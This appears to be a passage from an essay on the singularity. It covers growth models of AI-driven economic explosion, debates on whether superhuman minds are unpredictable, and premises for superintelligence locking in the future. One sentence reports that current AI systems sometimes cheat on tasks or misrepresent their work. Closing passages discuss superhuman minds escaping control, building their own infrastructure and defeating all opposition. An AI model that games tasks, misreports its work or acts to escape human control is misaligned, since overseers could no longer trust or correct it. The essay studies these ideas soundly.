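People who forecast "the singularity" for a particular year often don't specify which type they mean. Aghion and colleagues think Vinge had a Type II explosion in mind and Kurzweil a Type I. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, also list two milder possibilities. AI might lower the growth rate or permanently raise it to a new level, as the Industrial Revolution raised world growth from near zero to over 2% a year. Another such rise would transform people's lives but would not be an economic singularity.

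Hardly anyone expects output to become literally infinite, and Ord isn't sure that anyone working in the field does. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) rules it out on physical grounds, but allows that output might one day grow as fast as computing power has, at 20–30% a year. The practical question is therefore how much growth would speed up before something stopped it.

### What changes when machines can do all the work

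If a country doubled its machines and buildings today but kept the same workforce, it would produce much less than twice as much, because each machine would have fewer people to run it. Capital earns about 40% of income in the United States, so the usual formula gives 2^0.4, or about 1.32, times the original output. If machines could do the workers' jobs too, doubling the machines would double output.

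Growth would then follow a simple rule:

growth rate = g + sA − d

Here A is the output that each unit of machinery produces in a year, g is the rate at which new ideas improve A, s is the share of output that people invest in more machinery, and d is the share of machinery that wears out each year. Suppose that A starts at 0.35, g is 2% a year, s is 20% and d is 5%. Output at first grows by 2 + 7 − 5 = 4% a year. After 35 years each machine produces twice as much, and growth is 11%. After 70 years growth is 25%, and after 140 years it is above 100%. The growth rate keeps rising but is always finite, so this is a Type I explosion.

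In that example, ideas arrive at a steady pace. Aghion and colleagues also consider an economy in which people still produce the goods but machines do all the research, so ideas arrive faster as the number of machines grows:

dA/dt = K A^φ

A is now output per worker, K is the stock of machines, and φ measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. If φ is above 0, old ideas make new ones easier to find. Extra output is then invested in more machines, the machines find more ideas, and those ideas raise output again, with each round faster than the last. Aghion and colleagues show that output becomes infinite at a finite date, so this is a Type II explosion.

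If φ is 0 or less, this loop does not produce a Type II explosion unless machines also produce the goods, in which case they multiply fast enough to make up for ideas being hard to find. Aghion and colleagues compare research to fishing: AI might be a better fisherman than any human, but that would not put more fish in the pond. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a blog post from November 2026, reports some support for this view from AI research itself. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and that ideas in the field are probably getting harder to find.

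### When people were the machines

A loop of this kind may have operated for most of human history, with people in place of machines. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer combined two simple assumptions. Before modern times, extra food led to more people instead of richer people. And everyone has some small chance of inventing something that others can copy, so a larger population invents more. The loop then has four steps:

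1. A new crop or tool lets the same land feed more people.
2. The population grows until living standards are back where they started.
3. The larger population produces more inventions each year.
4. The next improvement therefore comes sooner.

Kremer supplied a reason for the curve that von Foerster and his students fitted in 1960. If technology's percentage growth rate is proportional to the population P, and the population keeps up with technology, then P's percentage growth rate is also proportional to P. This gives dP/dt = cP², where c is a constant, and the solution is almost exactly their curve.

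He tested the idea in two ways. Over the past million years, until recent decades, the growth rate of the world's population had risen roughly in line with its size. He also compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, Eurasia and Africa, with the most land and people, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. On Flinders Island, near Tasmania, the inhabitants had died out thousands of years before. The comparison is suggestive, but five regions are a small sample, and they differed in crops and animals as well as size. The early population figures are also partly guesswork.

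The loop broke at its second step because people in industrial countries had fewer children as they became richer, so extra output raised living standards instead of the number of possible inventors. The number of researchers kept growing, largely because governments and companies trained more people and employed a larger share of them in research, but that share can't rise forever.

Machines that do research could restore the missing step. A company with more income can buy more of them within months, and changes in family life would not limit their number. Growth theory therefore gives a definite reason to expect acceleration, which Kurzweil's charts of milestones do not. It also implies that the machines would have to replace researchers, not merely help them.

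### A smooth curve or a few jumps

Kremer's model describes smooth acceleration, but Robin Hanson read the same history as a few sudden jumps. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted world output over two million years with three modes of growth, each with its own constant doubling time.

| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | |
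| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

If a fourth mode brought a similar speed-up, output would double every nine to sixteen days. Hanson thought the pattern "weakly" suggested that such a mode might appear within a century. The evidence is weak because the pattern rests on only two transitions. The 6.3-year doubling time is also an estimate of where industrial growth was heading, and the world economy has never grown that fast. In its fastest period, from 1950 to 1973, it took nearly fifteen years to double.

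Hanson's modes would not be a singularity of either type, even if the economy doubled every two weeks. Growth within each mode is exponential, so the growth rate jumps when a mode begins and then stays constant until the next one, which may never come.

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, fitted a hyperbolic model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. Unlike von Foerster, he included random variation that can hasten or delay the explosion, so his model produces a range of dates, with a median of 2047. An older study, *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, had put the date at 2052, give or take ten years, using both population and economic data.

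Roodman took the result as a sign that the world economy may be unstable over long periods, not as a literal forecast of infinite output in 2047. He showed that if growth uses up natural resources, similar feedback can end in collapse instead of explosion. He also found that growth in recent decades had been slower than his model predicted. This is the most damaging caveat, because hyperbolic growth requires the growth rate to keep rising, and the growth rate of world output has fallen from about 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% now.

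The data on the distant past are so sparse that Hanson's jumps and Roodman's curve fit them about equally well, but the two have different implications for the present. A long spell of steady growth is evidence against Roodman's smooth hyperbola, but is expected between jumps in Hanson's account. Hanson's account is therefore very hard to refute, and history gives little help in dating the next jump.

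### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, who won the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, looked for warning signs of a singularity in recent data. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), he built a model in which growth accelerates because computers and software replace other inputs, then derived the signs that should appear in economic statistics as the acceleration approaches.

*Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Hanson's blog, describes a typical run of the model, in which the workforce is constant and technology makes capital 10% more productive every year. Growth speeds up even though innovation doesn't, because producers increasingly use capital in place of labour, so a growing part of the economy improves at 10% a year.

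| What Nordhaus measured | What an approaching singularity implies | What he found |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Rising | Slowing |
| Capital's share of income | Rising towards 100% | Rising slowly |
| Price of capital goods | Falling ever faster | Falling slowly, except for computers |
| Capital relative to output | Rising | Falling slightly |
| Computers and software as a share of capital | Rising towards 100% | Rising slowly |
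| Wage growth | Accelerating | Slowing |

Four of the six indicators moved in the wrong direction. The other two moved in the right direction, but would take about a century to reach the levels the model requires. Nordhaus also looked at what people buy and found little sign that cheap information was crowding out other spending. He concluded that the singularity "is not near", meaning not before 2100 according to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum.

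The *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* published a revised version in 2021, and Nordhaus released his data and code, so anyone can run the tests again. Productivity is the easiest result to update. In the United States, output per hour grew by nearly 3% a year during the first internet boom, from 1995 to 2004, about 1.5% a year from then until the pandemic, and about 2% a year since. The recent rate is higher than when Nordhaus began, but still lower than during the boom. Capital's share of income is about 40%, far from 100%.

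These tests suit a singularity that approaches gradually. In Nordhaus's model, growth takes decades to build up, so the signs appear long before the singularity. If machines able to replace most workers arrived within a few years, productivity and wages might look ordinary until shortly before it. The tests also can't distinguish the two types of explosion because, as Kendiukhov points out, Nordhaus does not separate growth that explodes at a finite date from growth that explodes only as time goes to infinity.

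### When a tenth of the work stays slow

The bottlenecks that limit AI research could limit the whole economy too, and this is the main objection to an economic singularity. Suppose that AI makes nine-tenths of the work in an economy m times faster and leaves a tenth at human speed. If every product needs all the tasks in fixed proportions, output is

1 / (0.9/m + 0.1)

times its old level. With m = 10, output rises 5.3 times. With m = 1,000 it rises 9.9 times, and no speed-up, however large, can raise it more than 10 times.

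This calculation is an extreme case, because people can often use more of one thing and less of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. It is 0 when the proportions are fixed, as with cars and steering wheels. When it is 1, people keep spending the same share of their income on something as it gets cheaper. Below 1 that share falls, and above 1 it rises. For an elasticity σ other than 1, if workers move freely to the tasks that remain slow, the formula becomes

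(0.9/m^(1−σ) + 0.1)^(−1/(1−σ))

| Elasticity | Output if m = 10 | Output if m = 1,000 | Output if m has no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 6.8 times | 61 times | 100 times |
| 0.8 | 7.5 times | 271 times | 100,000 times |
| 1 | 7.9 times | 501 times | no limit |

With any elasticity below 1, output has a ceiling until the last tenth of the work improves too, so neither type of explosion can continue. The height of the ceiling varies enormously, but the four cases look much alike when m is only 10, so the early effects of AI will reveal little about where the ceiling is. Estimates of the elasticity range from below 1 to above 1, and most models in this debate use 0.5 or less for tasks.

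Aghion and colleagues expect the ceiling to matter. They note that computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, while the efficiency of power stations has improved only modestly and the laws of thermodynamics limit further gains. Output ends up depending on whatever is essential and hard to improve. Charles Jones, one of the three, points out in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026) that we each have 100 million times more transistors on our desks than people had in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. He calls the tasks that improve slowly "weak links".

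With an elasticity of exactly 1, however, automation need not be complete. Aghion and colleagues give a case in which machines do half the tasks in production and half the tasks in research, and output still becomes infinite at a finite date, provided ideas raise output strongly enough. (Jones has since marked one step of the published proof as wrong and referred readers to a correct one by Philip Trammell.)

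In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu asked whether AI could raise world growth about tenfold, to roughly 30% a year, which is a less demanding standard than either type of explosion. They gave three reasons to think it could. First, an AI workforce can grow along with output, which would restore the old feedback loop between population and ideas. Second, that workforce can grow very fast. Third, if companies automate a large part of the economy in a short time, output has to rise very quickly during that period. They also reviewed nine objections, including bottlenecks, regulation and the difficulty of making AI do what people want.

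The last reason is a good reply to the bottleneck calculation, which limits how far output can rise but not how fast. Output that rose tenfold over twenty years would grow 12% a year. The other two reasons require AI that can replace people almost everywhere, and the objection is that AI can't do this. Erdil and Besiroglu found most of the objections unlikely to be decisive, but did not think anyone should be highly confident of explosive growth. They left open how strictly governments would regulate AI and how much physical bottlenecks would matter.

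### The dispute of 2026

Heads of AI companies and their staff often predict economic growth of 10% a year or more. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (9 September 2026), the economists Moll and Imas reply that such rates are "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable expectation. They do think an explosion in what AI can do is already happening, and they admit that a textbook growth model will produce an economic explosion if given suitable numbers.

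They advise considering the size of the economy before its growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year, which would be more than twice the usual American rate. One that grows by 16.6% a year is ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30. Anyone who predicts such rates should be able to describe an economy a hundred times the present size and explain what people would buy in it.

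Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth needs five things to happen together:

- Companies automate work quickly, throughout the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on whatever machines produce, and not on land, personal services or other things that machines can't supply.
- Somebody can afford the extra output, and companies invest enough to produce it.
- Cyberattacks using AI don't destroy much of the gain.
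- AI automates research and makes technology itself advance explosively.

The condition about spending is the elasticity question again, and it is probably the most important. If people spend the money they save on cheap software on housing and restaurant meals, the fastest-improving parts of the economy will become a smaller and smaller share of it. The condition about research looks unnecessary, because economists at Anthropic have a model, covered in the next part of this section, in which growth reaches 15% with hardly any contribution from faster research. Moll has also bet money that US output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033.

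John Quiggin, an Australian economist, realised when he read this discussion that he had sketched the analysis two decades before. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, published on 19 October, Quiggin (2026) reposted his 2005 *Singularity draft review*, about Kurzweil's book, which described two futures for cheap computing. Computers might do much the same things as before at almost no cost, and so matter less and less to growth. Or they might take over one industry after another, and each industry would then improve as fast as computers. He thought this had happened to communications around 1990, when technical progress there jumped from 4 or 5% a year to 70%.

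The outcome depends on the elasticity of demand for computing. If it is above 1, total spending on computing rises as computing gets cheaper, and computing's share of the economy grows. If it is below 1, that share falls. Growth can continue at its familiar pace only if the elasticity is very close to 1, a condition Quiggin called a knife-edge.

The elasticity can be somewhat above or below 1 for decades without dramatic effects, which may be why nobody noticed the threshold. If the price of computing halves every two years, it falls about 1,000-fold over twenty years, and total spending on computing changes by a factor of 1,000^(elasticity − 1). With an elasticity of 1.1, spending doubles, so an industry that began at 3% of a steady economy would reach 6%. With 0.9, it would shrink to 1.5%. Either change would look ordinary. With an elasticity of 1.5, spending would rise 32-fold, and computing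 would take over nearly the whole economy.

Quiggin's argument is more modest than his title. He gives conditions for rapid growth but no date. In 2005 he judged demand to be slightly more than elastic and did not rule out a great acceleration. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (29 November 2026), he applies the argument to the boom in data centres. He now finds it a bit more plausible that AI will transform a few fields, such as programming and mathematics, but leave most others alone, and that investors will therefore lose most of the money they have put into data centres, though he adds that no one can tell for sure.

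Jones takes a middle position. American output per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. He expects weak links to delay any acceleration, possibly by decades, but thinks growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automates nearly all of them. He joined Anthropic on 30 June 2026, after finishing the article.

### An American economy of $44 trillion

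In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who says the singularity is already here, presented a scenario in which US output reaches about $44 trillion by 2030. The figure comes from a model by the company's economists, including Jones. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* compares three scenarios against an economy without AI, which would produce about $33.5 trillion in 2030 at 2025 prices.

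| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| US output in 2030 | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
| Gain over no AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| Workers' share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

If output is about $31 trillion in 2026, the extreme scenario requires it to grow by an average of about 9% a year for four years. The growth is uneven, with little effect before 2028 and a rate of 15% a year by 2030. At that rate the economy would double about every five years.

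The United States has grown faster than this scenario projects, although Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that the scenario has no historical precedent. According to official figures, US output rose by 17.7% in 1941, 18.9% in 1942 and 17.0% in 1943, as the government mobilised for war and put the unemployed to work. Growth at the scenario's speed has no precedent in a rich country at peace with few idle workers.

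Even so, the extreme scenario isn't an economic singularity. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) state in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* that their model cannot generate one. The model runs only to 2030 and leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. AI speeds up research only a little because physical tasks hold it back, and the faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1% in all three scenarios. Nearly all the growth comes from AI taking over work that people do now. Companies can gain from automating a given task only once, so this growth ends when no suitable tasks are left.

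Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios. They regard the small contribution from research as a lower bound, and more than one economist who read a draft thought they might be underestimating it. Others thought the extreme scenario was closer to a thought experiment. It also omits advanced robots, which would matter more further into the future.

Official forecasters expect nothing close to an economic singularity. *AI's phony war?* reports that the Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve project growth of under 2% a year for the next decade, and the investment bank Goldman Sachs projects just over 2%. It also cites an estimate by Daron Acemoglu, another Nobel laureate, that AI might add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. For comparison, US output grew by 2.8% in 2024.

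The extreme scenario would be obvious by 2029, but it would not show whether a singularity had begun. If growth reached 15% and then levelled off or fell, that would mean companies had automated a great deal of work in a short time. For a Type I or Type II explosion, growth would have to keep rising, to 20%, 30% and beyond, as machines improved and multiplied.

### Whether growth could slow down again

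The world as a whole has never gone back from one of Hanson's modes to an earlier one, whether from industry to farming or from farming to foraging. Trying to give up industry now would be disastrous, since roughly half the population depends on food grown with synthetic fertiliser. As with population, a return is so hard because of the size the economy has already reached, however fast it got there.

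The growth rate itself can easily fall again without a country dismantling its industries. American output fell by more than 11% in 1946, when the government stopped buying weapons. Japan grew by around 10% a year in the 1960s and has averaged about 1% since the early 1990s. China grew by about 10% a year for three decades and now grows at about half that rate.

People can slow a Type I explosion by investing less, because growth depends on how much they invest. In the earlier example, 20% of output goes into new machines, and growth reaches 25% a year after 70 years. If people then cut that share to 3.6%, just enough to replace the machines that wear out, growth would immediately fall to 2%. They would keep everything they already had and have more to spend in the meantime.

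A country that slowed its growth alone could suffer for it. If it grew by 2% a year while rivals that started at the same size grew by 15%, each rival's economy would be eleven times as large as its own after twenty years. China had a much larger economy than Britain in 1839, but lost a war to Britain within three years, largely because Britain had industrialised and China had not. A government that feared a similar defeat might keep investing even if most of its citizens would prefer to slow down. That would be a loss of control, though a treaty between the leading countries could restore it.

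Whoever decides how to use the output can also slow growth. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, workers would earn about $20 trillion in 2030, almost exactly what they would earn without AI, and the extra $11 trillion would go to the owners of capital. The owners could still slow growth by investing less. Whether everyone else would keep enough power to make them do so depends on politics and law, which the growth rate does not determine.

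## The event horizon, or a future that cannot be predicted

Vinge argues that once minds greater than human exist, people can no longer know what will happen. By contrast, economists who disagree about an economic singularity can at least agree on what to measure afterwards, such as output and wages. Yudkowsky calls Vinge's view the event horizon school, a name that makes it easy to assume that nobody can return from a future that nobody can foresee.

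### What Vinge claimed

Vinge encountered this problem as a novelist. In his *Omni* piece, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he wrote that an author setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep that world intelligible. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), reprinted by The Decoder, he wrote that "our models must be discarded" and that science-fiction writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future".

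The two phrases suggest claims of different strength. The weaker claim is that today's models will fail. Wage forecasts, for example, assume that employers need human workers. But when a model fails, people can look for another. When Newton's theory of gravity was found to be slightly wrong about Mercury's orbit, physicists replaced it with Einstein's, which predicted the orbit better. Vinge seems to allow for this in another version of the passage, which Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes. There he writes that extrapolation breaks down and "new models must be applied".

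The strong claim is that no model people could build would work after the singularity. The image of an opaque wall suggests this, and so does Vinge's word "unknowable". Yet in the same essay he predicts that superhuman minds will not be humanity's tools, that they will communicate far faster than speech allows, and that they may copy and merge parts of themselves.

### The argument from chess

The case for the strong claim, as Yudkowsky summarised it in 2007, has three steps:

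1. To know what a more intelligent mind will choose, a person would have to be at least as intelligent.
2. After superhuman minds appear, the future will depend on what they choose.
3. People of merely human intelligence therefore can't predict that future.

His example, in the essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Arbital, a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed many articles on AI, turns the example into a short proof. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move. Hardly anyone plays that well, so hardly anyone can always predict its moves. Deep Blue's programmers had to give up knowing what it would do to build a program that played better than they did.

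The proof is sound, but it applies only to predicting every move. A beginner can predict some of a champion's moves, such as recapturing a queen, without playing like a champion. The game also has to be complicated enough for extra intelligence to help. *What is Vinge's principle?* gives noughts and crosses as an exception, because people can already play it perfectly, so a superintelligence could do no better.

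The second step has a bigger problem, because people can often predict an outcome without predicting the choices that lead to it. In chess, they can calculate the expected result from the players' ratings. If a player's rating is D points below the opponent's, the player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

1/(1 + 10^(D/400))

A club player rated 1,500 who faces a champion rated 2,800 has an expected score of about 0.0006, equivalent to one draw in roughly 900 games. If the player has a 40% chance of guessing each of the champion's moves, the chance of guessing all of them in a 40-move game is 0.4^40, or about one in eight million billion. The player can therefore be nearly certain of losing despite having almost no chance of predicting every move the champion will make.

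Yudkowsky makes the same point in *Belief in Intelligence* with the example of a friend who drives to the airport. He can predict the destination without knowing the turns, because he knows where his friend wants to go and that his friend can find the way. *What is Vingean uncertainty?* contrasts this with uncertainty about random actions, using an opponent who chooses at random among moves that look reasonable. The opponent's next move would be just as hard to guess as a champion's, but the result would be uncertain too.

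This reply to the strong claim works best when the goal is known and one side is much stronger than the other. Everyone knows that a chess program is trying to win, but if nobody knows what a superhuman mind wants, predicting that it will get what it wants gives us almost no information. The formula gives an expected score of ½ when two players have equal ratings, so a spectator can't say which of two equally strong champions will win. If several superhuman minds of similar ability had conflicting goals, people might be unable to predict the outcome even if they knew every goal.

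Chess also has fixed rules. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice who can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board still knows that it won't knock the board over. In the real world, nobody has a complete list of the possible actions.

### The 1998 symposium

Most of these points came up in a debate on Vinge's idea organised by the economist Robin Hanson. He invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Vinge replied to them, and an open discussion followed on an email list from 6 to 20 September. Vinge noticed that these critics objected most often to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable, whereas most people he had talked to doubted that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a human.

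The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought it unfortunate that people had made unpredictability part of the definition of the singularity. He argued that superintelligence might arrive and progress might become extremely fast without the future becoming unpredictable. He also pointed out that if nobody could know anything about the world after the singularity, people would have no reason to try to make that world good, because they couldn't foresee the effects of their efforts.

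Bostrom then made some predictions of his own. A superintelligence would spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents competed, economists could predict some of their behaviour. And because a superintelligence could arrange the world as it wished, a forecaster mainly needed to know what it valued. Bostrom expected it to have its makers' values unless they made a serious mistake. Each set of values that influential people were likely to hold when it was created would therefore lead to one possible end state. He called this the "track hypothesis", since a world that started down one track would follow it to the end.

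The weak point is the exception for mistakes. Current AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, presumably against their makers' intentions, so makers' values are an unreliable guide to how their machines will behave. Bostrom also conceded that people might know what a superintelligence valued and still be unable to work out what arrangement of matter would best serve those values.

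Physical limits are a safer basis for prediction. Another contributor, Michael Nielsen, gave the example of a 1982 proof that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. The proof relied only on facts that physicists had known since the 1920s, and it applies to a superintelligence too. If relativity is right, no machine built in 2050 can affect a star 100 light years away before 2150. Such predictions are firm but leave out most of what people want to know, and Nielsen wasn't sure that anyone could say much about future politics or economies.

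Vinge compared humans trying to understand superhuman minds to goldfish trying to understand humans. Hanson replied that goldfish fail because they can't think abstractly at all, whereas people can, and so should be able to follow an explanation of a more capable mind, at least in outline. He expected the future to get gradually harder to predict the further ahead we look, as it always has, and saw no sign of a point where prediction suddenly becomes impossible.

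The programmer Hal Finney thought that even insects could predict people better than the comparison implied. In a post collected in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he observes that butterflies avoid large animals, including people, and that lice and cockroaches thrive alongside us. Their instincts are a crude model of human behaviour that is good enough for their purposes. But insects acquired those instincts over many generations, as the ones with worse instincts died, and people would have no such history with superhuman minds. Insects' instincts also don't warn them when a farmer is about to spray a field.

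Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He still felt that the strong claim was right, but he was prepared to defend a milder one, that progress in a superhuman world would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He had also come to think that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than that of a human mind, with the rest of the mind supplying extraordinarily good intuition. Hanson found the milder wording hard to object to, but nine days later he complained that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". The milder claim is much easier to believe, but it does not imply that the future after superhuman intelligence cannot be predicted.

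### What happens at a black hole's horizon

The radius of a black hole's event horizon is 2GM/c², where G is the gravitational constant, M is the black hole's mass and c is the speed of light. A black hole with the mass of the Sun would have a horizon radius of about 3 kilometres. The black hole at the centre of our galaxy is about four million times as massive as the Sun, so its horizon has a radius of about 12 million kilometres.

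Whether a traveller notices the crossing depends on the black hole's size. Gravity pulls harder on the nearer end of the body, and the difference at the horizon is inversely proportional to the square of the black hole's mass. For a black hole of ten solar masses, the difference between head and feet is about 20 million times Earth's gravity, and the traveller would die long before reaching the horizon. For the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, it is about a ten-thousandth of Earth's gravity, too little to feel, so the traveller would cross unharmed and live for about another minute.

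The location of the horizon also depends on the future, because the horizon surrounds all the places from which light will never escape. For example, a traveller could be floating at the centre of a huge, thin shell of light that is collapsing inwards from all sides and carries as much energy as the mass of 6.5 billion Suns. The traveller would be behind an event horizon for the last day and a half before the shell arrives, because any signal sent outwards in that time would meet the shell too late to escape. No measurement on board could reveal this, because the shell's gravity cancels out in the space inside it and no warning can travel faster than the light in the shell.

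| At a black hole | In history |
|---|---|
| Nothing that crosses can return | True only if something in particular prevents it, because history has no equivalent of the limit set by the speed of light |
| No signal gets out | True of every future date, since nobody receives news from next week |
| A traveller may notice nothing | Possible |
| The horizon's location depends on the whole future | Partly true, because later events can turn an apparently permanent loss into a temporary one |

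The event horizon is a poor image for unpredictability. Physicists can't observe what happens inside a black hole, but they can predict much of it, which is how they know the traveller has about a minute left. Their equations work at the horizon and fail at the singularity in the centre. Vinge's original comparison, with the centre of a black hole, therefore fits his claim better than "event horizon", Yudkowsky's name for Vinge's school. Vinge told the symposium that he had wanted a word for a place where a simple, smooth model fails and a more complicated description is needed.

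Bostrom made better use of the event horizon in August 2026, in remarks to Business Insider quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* He said that it may be impossible to know exactly when humanity enters the singularity. Someone who falls into a black hole, he explained, crosses the horizon and is permanently cut off from the rest of the universe, but at that moment "everything still seems the same as before". He was describing a crossing that nobody notices or can reverse, rather than a failure of prediction.

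Bostrom is right that people could cross such a horizon without noticing, so the fact that life seems normal isn't evidence either way about whether they could still turn back. People in 1750 could also have said that they might already have crossed some invisible line, and nothing they noticed could have refuted it. To make the idea more than a bare possibility, someone has to explain what would stop people from going back, as gravity does at a black hole. Bostrom did not claim that the crossing had happened. He saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, in systems that can't yet keep learning as they work.

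The comparison also fails because a black hole's event horizon depends on what will actually happen, while a point of no return in history depends on what people could do if they tried. A society that could give up a technology but never does, because it never wants to, has not passed a point of no return.

### A horizon that moves as people approach it

An English farmer in 1500 could have correctly predicted much about 1550, such as that his grandsons would plough with animals and bake bread from their own grain. He would not have foreseen that the king would break with Rome and close the monasteries, or that food prices would rise about fivefold over the century. He could have said almost nothing useful about today's world, with its eight billion people and machines that answer questions.

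So today's world was far beyond his prediction horizon, the time past which present knowledge no longer supports useful forecasts. But his descendants never reached that horizon. Each generation could see some decades ahead, and the horizon moved forward as they did, like the horizon at sea. Its distance also varies by subject. Astronomers can now predict eclipses centuries ahead, while nobody can reliably predict next week's share prices.

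The prediction horizon for a subject is the latest date that useful forecasts can reach. If forecasts reach 20 years ahead, the horizon is 2046 for someone in 2026 and 2056 for someone in 2036. If their reach shrinks to 15 years over that decade, the horizon still moves forward, to 2051. It stays at 2046 only if the reach shrinks by a full year every year. Faster change can therefore shorten the reach of forecasts without creating a fixed date beyond which nobody will ever be able to forecast.

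The year before the symposium, Bostrom (1997) raised a related objection in an email headed *Re: Black Goo*. He argued that if a singularity is defined by the failure of prediction, whether it occurs depends on who is predicting and when. It would not occur for anyone who found a way to make a meaningful prediction, even during an intelligence explosion. He proposed calling this kind of limit "the horizon" and keeping "singularity" for the explosion itself.

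Vinge agreed in September 1998 that someone who became more than human would see a horizon. He still preferred "singularity" because he expected a change as large as the one from a chimpanzee to a human. People have adapted to past technologies with the minds they already had, but he doubted that those minds would be enough for this change. He also questioned whether someone would still be the same person afterwards. An embryo becomes a child, he wrote, but it would be odd to describe the child as an embryo that has kept moving towards its horizon.

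His first reason is a good one. A newborn brought from 1500 to the present would grow up to use a telephone as easily as anyone else. The horizon kept moving for the farmer's descendants because each generation could learn what the last one had discovered. If superhuman minds relied on ideas that unenhanced people could not be taught, the horizon might stay close to those people indefinitely.

It is uncertain whether such ideas exist. Damien Sullivan, another participant in the email discussion, noted that supposedly no single person fully understands a Boeing 747. People can still build one because somebody understands each part and companies coordinate the specialists. This works as long as people can divide a design into parts that somebody can understand, but designs by superhuman minds might not divide that way.

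### Not seeing ahead and not coming back

A change can have unpredictable results without being irreversible, and vice versa.

| | People could undo it | People could not undo it |
|---|---|---|
| People could predict the result | Closing a road for a street party | Burning the only copy of a manuscript |
| People could not predict the result | The American ban on alcohol, which began in 1920 and ended in 1933 | The release of cane toads in Australia in 1935 to eat beetles |

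Few supporters of Prohibition in the United States expected it to enrich gangsters as much as it did, but Americans repealed it within fourteen years. The Australians who released about 2,400 toads in Queensland also misjudged what would follow, and the country now has hundreds of millions of them. Australians can't reverse the release as Americans reversed Prohibition, because the toads breed faster than people can catch them.

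The strong claim of unpredictability conflicts with the claim that the singularity is a point of no return. "Nobody will be able to go back" is a prediction about the world after superhuman minds appear. If people can know nothing about that world, they can't know this either. Vinge makes both claims in his 1993 essay, describing the future as unknowable and the change as a runaway "beyond any hope of control".

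The milder claim, that the future will be harder to understand, does matter for reversibility, because it makes any promise that people could undo the change less reliable. In the earlier example of a government considering a new technology, going ahead at once was worth 10 if the government could cancel without loss and 5 if it couldn't, while waiting to learn the truth was worth 8. Let q be the probability that the government will still be able to cancel when it needs to. Going ahead is then worth 5 + 5q, which is more than 8 only if q is above 0.6. A government that is 90% sure it could cancel should go ahead, but one that is only 50% sure should wait.

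However, if nothing beyond the prediction horizon could be predicted, we would learn nothing about it from a year of research. Waiting would then be pointless, and the only cautious choice would be never to go ahead.

The better arguments for a point of no return depend on what people can predict. The club player is sure to lose to the champion because the champion is stronger and wants to win. Similarly, if a superhuman mind had as large an advantage over people in the real world, and wanted something they wanted to prevent, people could expect it to succeed even if they didn't know how it would. In Bostrom's track hypothesis, the future is also partly predictable because nobody can leave the track.

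Both arguments assume that superhuman minds would not need anything that people could withhold. Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, told the symposium that such minds would still rely on people for physical power. Vinge thought they would soon have their own infrastructure. If Benford is right, people could stop these minds by cutting off their power, even without being able to understand them.

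## Whether superintelligence could fix the future for good

Benford thought that superhuman minds would still depend on people for physical power. Anyone who calls superintelligence a point of no return has to explain why that dependence would end, and why people couldn't simply wait for the new order to collapse, as past empires have. The strongest argument of this kind has four premises:

1. People build superintelligent systems.
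2. Those systems, or the people who direct them, become able to defeat any opposition.
3. They can preserve their goals indefinitely.
4. Nothing from outside disrupts them.

If all four premises are true, and whoever rules wants to keep ruling, then some features of the future are fixed. This is lock-in, the most demanding sense of "irreversible". The first two premises alone would imply only a loss of control, which might be temporary.

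The second premise describes a decisive advantage, one that no coalition of rivals could resist. Being far ahead is not enough. For example, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it still could not dictate terms to the Soviet Union.

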